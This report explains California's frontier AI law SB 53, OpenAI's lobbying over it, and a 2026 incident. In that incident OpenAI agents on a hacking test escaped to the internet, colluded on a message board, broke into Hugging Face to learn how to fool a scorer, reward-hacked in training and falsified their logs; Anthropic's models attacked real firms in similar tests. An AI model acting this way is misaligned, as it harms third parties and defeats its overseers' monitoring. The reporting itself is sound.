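# OpenAI's August 2026 call to strengthen California's frontier AI safety law, SB 53

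## What does California's SB 53 require of AI developers?

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team published a LinkedIn post asking California to strengthen SB 53, the state's safety law for the most powerful AI models. The post asked for two amendments, one requiring developers to monitor their models for serious incidents during training and testing, and the other requiring stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Companies rarely ask for more regulation of themselves, and OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). No other major AI lab had yet called for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The timing also drew notice because in July two of OpenAI's own models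 had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, while being tested.

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Newsom had vetoed Wiener's first attempt, a stricter bill called SB 1047, in September 2024. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, an analysis for legislators (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), called the result "very light-touch", since developers must explain how they handle the worst risks but the state prescribes no particular standard for handling them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes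 the underlying idea as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. The enacted law relies more on trust than on checking. An earlier draft required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

### Training, evaluation and release

OpenAI's request concerns the months before a model's public release, a period with several stages that starts with training. In the first long training run, called pre-training, computers process an enormous body of data and adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers usually then train the model further. Fine-tuning fits it to particular tasks, and reinforcement learning uses rewards and penalties to steer its behaviour towards a goal.

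Evaluation means testing what the model can do or tends to do. Developers evaluate unfinished models as well as finished ones, so evaluation overlaps with training. They often switch off some safeguards to see the model's full abilities. A developer may also use a model internally, for example to write code, well before release. Release is the last stage, when customers or the public get access.

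The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines only one of these stages, release, which it calls "deploy". Deploying a frontier model means giving a third party access to use, modify or copy it, or to combine it with other software. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A developer can therefore share a model with an outside testing firm, or let thousands of its own staff use it every day, without legally deploying it.

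### Whom the law covers

SB 53's thresholds are based on computing power and revenue. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on a broad data set, whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (a hundred trillion trillion basic calculations). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so further training can push a model over the threshold.

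A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to, counting both the computing power already used and the computing power the developer intends to use. A company therefore comes under the law when it begins a large enough training run. The law defines the model itself in the past tense, as one that "was trained" with that much computing power, so it is not entirely clear whether a model partway through its first run qualifies.

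SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, defined as frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. An earlier draft set the threshold at $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the change among several late concessions to the bill's opponents.

In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025), Singer and Phillips-Robins cited outside estimates that only a few models had crossed SB 53's computing threshold by October 2025, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. They expected other major labs to follow soon. They also noted that computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold at the time, although US government testers had found them far easier to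 hijack than comparable American models.

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which is a narrower term than it sounds. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

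- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model's contribution was not material. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. The definition covers "development" and "storage" as well as deployment, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk under the law before its release.

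### The published framework

Every large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework describes the company's approach to ten matters, including how it uses national and international standards, what thresholds it sets for dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies once a model reaches them, and how much it relies on outside assessors. The ten also include internal governance, the response to critical safety incidents and updates to the framework itself.

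The remaining items cover models that the public has not seen. The framework must describe the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. It must also describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model will get around its oversight mechanisms. Finally, it must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and protections when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

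The effect of SB 53's framework requirement depends on what each company writes, because the law sets no minimum level of security and names no test that a model must pass. A vague framework may satisfy the duty to describe an approach while committing the company to very little. Since a company that breaks its own published framework breaks the law, a cautious legal department has a reason to keep the promises modest.

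The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

### Reports at release and on internal use

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a separate transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. The system cards that AI companies already publish with new models can serve as the report if they contain this information.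 Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

Large frontier developers must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another "reasonable schedule" and tells the agency in writing. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal for them. Only agency staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier draft of the law would have made the assessments public. The duty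 covers assessments that a company has made, so what Cal OES learns depends a good deal on how often and how thoroughly the company assesses itself.

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

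### Critical safety incidents

Frontier developers must also report what goes wrong, if it goes wrong in one of four ways. The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident as any of the following:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their unauthorised modification or exfiltration (copying them out of the developer's systems), where death or bodily injury results;
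2. harm that occurs because a catastrophic risk has materialised;
3. loss of control of a frontier model, where someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, where this happens outside any evaluation meant to draw out such behaviour, and the manner of the deception shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

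Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. Legislators narrowed some of the categories from earlier drafts to cover only events that result in harm. Singer and Phillips-Robins called the result "a high bar" and wrote that it reduces companies' paperwork but may leave governments with less information to help them deal with later harms. Press summaries tend to make the bar look lower. Quiroz-Gutierrez, for instance, wrote of incidents that lead to "injuries or damages", but property damage in which nobody is hurt counts only under the category of materialised catastrophic risk.

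A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in immediate danger of being killed or seriously hurt, the developer has only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. Both deadlines apply to all frontier developers, including those below the revenue threshold. The reporting form covers the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports.

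Cal OES must review the reports developers send. It may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they are exempt from public records requests. The agency may also designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute for the state's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses to follow the federal rule violates SB 53 if it fails to meet that rule's requirements.

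### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects whistleblowing by "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not prevent or punish their disclosures if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act. They may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter.

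The whistleblower chapter has its own, slightly broader list of critical safety incidents. The list covers foundation models in general, without the computing threshold, and includes theft of model weights that leads only to property damage. If an employee sues and shows that protected activity contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. The chapter does not protect contractors, although an earlier draft did. The penalty for retaliation is also small, at $10,000 per violation according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

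### One model, before and after release

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue last year starts training a new model in January, planning to use well over 10^26 operations. It has already published a framework and must follow it from the first day of training, including any commitments on securing unreleased weights. In April it evaluates the trained model. SB 53 does not require it to tell anyone that the tests have begun or how they went, but the company must run any tests its framework commits it to at this stage. In May it lends the model to an outside testing firm, which does not count as deployment. In June its engineers start using the model every day. This is extensive internal use, so the company must follow the review process in its framework and summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use in its next submission to Cal OES.

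The company must publish the transparency report by the day it opens the model to paying customers in September. If it had abandoned the model in August, it would not have had to publish one. The incident rules and the whistleblower protections apply even before release. Once the model meets the definition of a frontier model, the company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

### Penalties and yearly reviews

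Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under these rules. The penalty depends on severity, with a maximum of $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. A large frontier developer risks a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones must report incidents but face no fine under that section if they don't. LawAI observes that Cal OES, which receives the reports, has no clear power to make a company change its conduct.

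The Act overrides local rules on the same subject adopted since the start of 2025, and it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

The California Legislature expected the law to become outdated, so it required yearly reports, with the first due around 1 January 2027. Cal OES will report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General on disclosures from whistleblowers, both in anonymised and aggregated form. The Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, considering international standards and how easily a company can tell in advance whether the law will apply to it. Its recommendations take effect only if the Legislature acts on them. The department is not required to review the definition of a critical safety incident. A proposal to expand incident reporting came from a separate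 review that Newsom ordered, and it was still only a recommendation when the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced it on 18 November.

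## Why did OpenAI oppose the law in 2025?

OpenAI made largely the same objection to SB 53 as it had to SB 1047 a year earlier. It argued that the federal government, not California, should regulate the most powerful AI models. Some reports confuse the two episodes and date OpenAI's opposition to SB 53 to 2024, when that bill did not yet exist.

### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have needed safety protocols before they started training, including cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk.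 The bill would also have required outside audits, let the Attorney General demand unredacted records, and created a state Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

On 21 August 2024, OpenAI sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle, and that states would dilute that expertise by competing for the same few specialists. He also warned of a patchwork of state laws and of engineers leaving California. He thought states should keep to narrower subjects, such as deepfakes, bias in hiring and the building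 of data centres.

Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the new board but objected to a state running them and said little about their content. Kwon also warned that companies might leave California. Wiener called this a "tired argument", Fortune (2024) reported, because the bill would cover any company serving Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. His reply did not address another possibility Kwon raised, quoting Representative Zoe Lofgren, that companies might not release some models in California.

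The Assembly passed the bill 49–15, as Senator Scott Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, but Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he criticised the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it would impose strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system, even when no one was using it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what the models could do. But he did not accept OpenAI's main argument, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act.

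### How SB 53 grew

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead his working group. Their final report, released on 17 June 2025, favoured published safety practices, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party assessment, but did not endorse any particular bill.

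SB 53 was then a modest bill that protected whistleblowers and proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that added requirements for published safety protocols and incident reports (Senator Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). A week later, he agreed to changes proposed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, including independent audits and higher fines, both of which legislators later removed. The committee also proposed lowering the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50. The San Francisco Public Press judged that the bill was at its strongest that month.

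### Lehane's letter to Newsom

OpenAI made its case in a letter to Newsom on 11 August 2025 from its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) did not name SB 53, though the bill was the main frontier safety measure before the Legislature.

Lehane based his argument on two commitments OpenAI had just made. The company had committed to signing the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It had also agreed to work with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on evaluating its models' capabilities in areas that affect national security. Lehane argued that the Code already contained requirements like those California was considering, so the state should treat a developer as compliant once it had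 either signed such a framework or made a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency.

OpenAI's argument has some merit. Documenting the same precautions twice in different formats wastes effort, and federal agencies, unlike California, can run tests that need classified information. But SB 53 required companies to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. It did not require California to test anything, and an agreement with CAISI to test for dangerous capabilities meets none of these requirements. Signing the European Code came closer, but signatories need not publish their safety frameworks in full, as Transformer pointed out in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

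Lehane's condition was also very easy to meet, because he proposed that a developer should count as compliant when it signed. He did not say what California could do if the developer then broke its promises. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 53, argued that the proposal could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from key requirements (reported by Goldman (2025) in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique of the letter, called it "regulatory arbitrage", meaning an attempt to pick the more convenient regulator. The charge fits the CAISI option better than the European one, since the EU's Code is not lenient.

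OpenAI's second argument was against a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI (2025) expanded on it in a post the next day, warning that some of the 1,000 AI bills then before state legislatures could slow innovation without improving safety. It asked readers to imagine the Space Race if state-by-state rules had held up work on transistors. OpenAI did not say how many of the 1,000 bills dealt with frontier models, but the worry had some basis. New York's legislature had just passed its own frontier safety bill, the RAISE Act. It gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations.

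A large AI company can manage two reporting deadlines, even if they are a nuisance. The bigger difficulty was that Congress had passed no frontier safety law for California to harmonise with. The US Senate had also voted 99–1 that summer to remove a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. In practice, deferring to national rules meant relying on voluntary agreements until Congress agreed on something better.

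Lehane then warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". CEQA, a 1970 law, requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, and OpenAI blamed it for making housing dramatically harder to build. The comparison has some merit because CEQA, like SB 53, is largely about disclosure. Its history shows that a duty to produce documents can become a serious obstacle. But much of the delay under CEQA comes from the requirement that agencies finish their reviews before construction can start, and from lawsuits by a project's opponents. SB 53 did not require state approval before a release, and only the Attorney General could seek its civil penalties. Lehane was especially concerned for startups, but by August the bill already exempted developers with less than $100 million in revenue.

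His last argument was that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey the laws of a US state and would benefit if inconsistent standards burdened their American competitors. California would struggle to enforce a penalty against a company with no staff or assets in the United States. But how much Chinese companies would benefit depends on how heavy the burden is, and SB 53 mostly required documents that the leading labs already produced in some form. OpenAI was also about to sign up voluntarily to similar duties in Europe, which Chinese rivals could avoid by not signing. So the argument works only against duties that are additional and inconsistent, which makes it a version of the patchwork argument.

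At a hearing on 11 September, Diane Dixon, a Republican legislator, asked how the state could know that the bill would not stifle innovation. Wiener replied that safety and innovation were compatible, and that if the state did nothing and something went badly wrong, the public reaction could harm innovation far more.

### Anthropic and the trade associations

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, agreed with Lehane that federal rules would be better than a patchwork, but it endorsed the bill. In its letter of support, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic said that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington" and that SB 53 would require what it, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were already doing in similar ways. It feared that without the law, companies would have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes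 to compete. However, the bill had been softened by the time Anthropic endorsed it, as its letter mentions the confidential summaries of internal-use assessments that replaced public ones in September. The letter also contrasts the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

Of the other large developers, Google took no public position and Meta started a political action committee to resist AI regulation, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and several other business associations opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it.

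This last coalition had more specific complaints than Lehane. It wanted the law to apply based on a model's capabilities rather than its developer's size, which was close to Newsom's objection to SB 1047, and it cited DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. It argued that developers should not be held responsible for models that unrelated companies had modified. It compared publishing detailed cybersecurity practices to a bank putting the location of its security cameras online. The security concern is reasonable, although the bill let companies redact such details.

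### What legislators cut, and who asked

The bill changed on 29 August, when it left the Assembly's appropriations committee, and changed much more on 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns", but it did not say whose concerns led to which cut. Some of the changes closely match requests the Chamber of Commerce coalition made in July.

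| July 2025 draft | Law as passed | Requests on record |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent audits from 2030 | No audits | None known for this cut |
| Fines of up to $10 million | Fines of up to $1 million | None known for this cut; in September the coalition called even $1 million excessive for paperwork errors |
| Revenue threshold of $100 million | Threshold of $500 million for the heaviest duties | Lehane had asked for relief for smaller developers, without naming a figure |
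| Attorney General could redefine which developers the law covers | Department of Technology only advises the Legislature | The coalition objected to the Attorney General's power |
| Contractors protected as whistleblowers | Only certain employees protected | The coalition objected to including contractors |
| Assessments of internal use made public | Confidential summaries sent to Cal OES | The coalition objected to detailed disclosure in general |
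| False statements about risk banned regardless of intent | Reasonable statements made in good faith exempt | The coalition asked for an intent standard |
| No exceptions in the definition of catastrophic risk | Exceptions for publicly available information and immaterial contributions | The coalition asked for both exceptions |

Legislators also limited most reportable incidents to those that cause harm. They reduced the fines, but the July draft's $10 million maximum had applied only to a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A first violation of that kind carried a fine of at most $1 million, and a minor unknowing one at most $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first offence. The final law replaced these tiers with a single maximum. It also extended some reporting duties to frontier developers below the revenue threshold.

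Some of the cuts matched requests, but the official record does not show whether the requests caused them. Wiener's spokesman said that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all taken part in the discussions. When reporters asked who had requested particular edits, Wiener's office replied that it was "unable to answer these questions". The San Francisco Public Press later requested legislative records for an investigation and received letters sent to committees, but the Senate Rules Committee withheld any direct communications with Wiener and his staff. The most specific account came from Encode's Sunny Gandhi, who said that AI companies, which he did not name, had pressed Wiener's team about the risks of protecting too many whistleblowers.

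No public record ties any of the cuts to OpenAI. The law includes only a much weaker form of OpenAI's proposal, a clause that lets Cal OES accept an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's. The July draft had no such clause, so Lehane's letter may have influenced its addition, but nobody has documented who suggested it.

The Assembly passed the final bill 57–7 on 12 September, the Senate passed it 29–8 the next day, and Newsom signed it later that month.

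### Did OpenAI formally oppose SB 53?

In October 2025 Kwon said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The record supports him in a narrow sense, because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not list OpenAI among the bill's supporters or opponents, whereas the company had declared its opposition to SB 1047 in writing. Yet Lehane had asked Newsom to excuse companies like OpenAI from the state's requirements because of commitments they had already made. It is reasonable to call that opposition, even though OpenAI never asked for a veto in the letter. It is harder to establish what the company said in private. Transformer heard that the industry was making most of its complaints about SB 53 in Wiener's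 office and few of them in public.

Kwon was responding to a more serious accusation from Calvin, that OpenAI was using its lawsuit with Elon Musk to intimidate its critics. Encode had filed a brief in the case supporting some of Musk's arguments. In August, while the bill was still before the Legislature, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin at his home with a subpoena that OpenAI had issued as part of the lawsuit. Calvin said it demanded all his private communications about SB 53. Kwon replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were funding Encode. Goldman reported that Encode denied Musk funded it and handed over no documents. OpenAI did not obviously need a lawyer's correspondence about a state bill to find out who funded Encode, and its head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

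After Newsom signed the law, Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI had "worked to improve" it, which Calvin said was deeply at odds with his experience. Lehane still preferred national rules to state ones. "America leads best with clear, nationwide rules," he said in a statement quoted in *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*. But by December, the San Francisco Public Press reported, OpenAI was lobbying New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to bring the RAISE Act into line with SB 53. That would have removed some of the inconsistency between states that Lehane had complained about in August.

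## What happened in the Hugging Face incident?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be taking a hacking test in isolation broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and acknowledged that its models had been getting around their restrictions since May.

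### The test and the missing safeguards

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each task, a model must exploit a particular vulnerability in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI uses tests like this to find out how capable a model is at hacking and what safeguards it will need. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and for 198 of them, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer.

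OpenAI ran the models as agents, meaning each copy could use software tools and carry out a long series of steps without human help. Developers often switch off some safeguards in evaluations, and OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with cyberattacks. It also didn't run the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, although it already used them on many training runs and most internal coding work. Leaving out the monitors is harder to justify, because monitoring a model without intervening doesn't lower its score.

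OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But it made the estimate in hindsight, after working to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

### Warning signs in May and June

According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began during training on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not reach. It tried to get around the block on internet access and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in a shared internal system asking other agents for a missing file. Agents that were meant to work alone found such notes and started replying, turning the system into an improvised message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet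 access.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the shared system. A security tool raised an alert the next day. The staff who responded traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the system as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and the agents kept going until the system crashed on 4 July. OpenAI then opened a security incident, fixed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the system. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

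OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time of the crash, or understand how significant the agents' communication was. Its responders had identified the board a week earlier, so the failure by then was more in passing on the information than in detecting the board.

### The break-in

By 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board. On 10 July one of them found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed in a public dataset and shared them with the others. The next day agents got Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal data and then to run the agents' own commands. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the company's infrastructure to having administrator-level access in several places. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

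By OpenAI's count, the agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They took credentials for many of Hugging Face's internal systems, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. Another changed a private code repository, but the change never reached the company's products.

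In its 16 July notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or apps on its platform. It had also checked the software it publishes and found it clean. It was still assessing whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update on 28 July that the agents had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. Then, on 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a computer cluster in OpenAI's own research environment.

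### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI said that the models had been trying to steal the test's solutions. That explanation was incomplete. Within hours of setting up the new message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would disqualify a flag obtained in the wrong way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully by submitting the flags they already had.

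The impossible tasks contributed a great deal, because an agent that couldn't finish its task had plenty of time and a reason to look for another way. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI also found that training had encouraged reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI's later review showed that this kind of cheating became more common over the course of training.

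### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face discovered the attack with a detection system that uses AI to sort through security data. Its 16 July notice said an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion, but the company did not know which model was behind it. It had reported the attack to law enforcement.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating after an alert about unusual activity in its research environment. The following day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. OpenAI stopped the tests and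 publicly disclosed its role on 21 July, although SB 53 did not require it to report the incident to the state.

In its first statement, OpenAI said its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the activity in OpenAI's own systems. But OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, and its alert came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

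### Two models or three?

Reports differ on how many OpenAI models took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, but according to OpenAI's technical report there were two. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already available to customers. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few OpenAI staff used it. OpenAI initially called it a "pre-release model", but clarified a week later that it had never intended to release the model.

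A third model, also internal, was involved only in the 19 July break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The model used material left behind by the earlier agents and came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next major model. Reports of three models may be combining the two events.

### The outside review

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. The agreed review period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records they saw dated from 7 July or later.

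OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The internal research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other 5%. A few agents refused, but many took part even though they wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical.

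In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified part of the log of their own actions. The cases the reviewers found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. That is somewhat reassuring, although the same logs could also have misled a person relying on them.

The review answered seven questions. They concerned which models took part, what instructions they had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last of these. The reviewers agreed not to examine:

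- the earlier episodes in training, or how the behaviour had developed there;
- the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems;
- how far the security breach extended, and how well the safeguards worked;
- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes.

These exclusions leave OpenAI as the main source for the warning signs of May and June. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published review, although the reviewers said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting reviewers in, and that this concern affected some of their editing decisions, but they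 stood by their findings.

The records were far too long for the three reviewers to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. The broad findings still seem solid, since the messages and the attack left many traces, but the details of what the agents were thinking are less certain.

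### Similar cases at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, and reported them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target in its exercise, and got into a database of several hundred records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's systems. In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application,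 but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic and an outside testing company, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left internet access open by mistake, so Claude did not have to break out of anything. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet. In every case one agent worked alone, whereas hundreds had cooperated against Hugging Face. Hugging Face had caught its intruders itself, but the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed nothing.

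At first Anthropic described its cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It took a harsher view in September, after finding that Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence that it was on the real internet. The model usually carried on even when researchers reran parts of the test with clearer clues. The research model may have stopped only by luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns. Anthropic also reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

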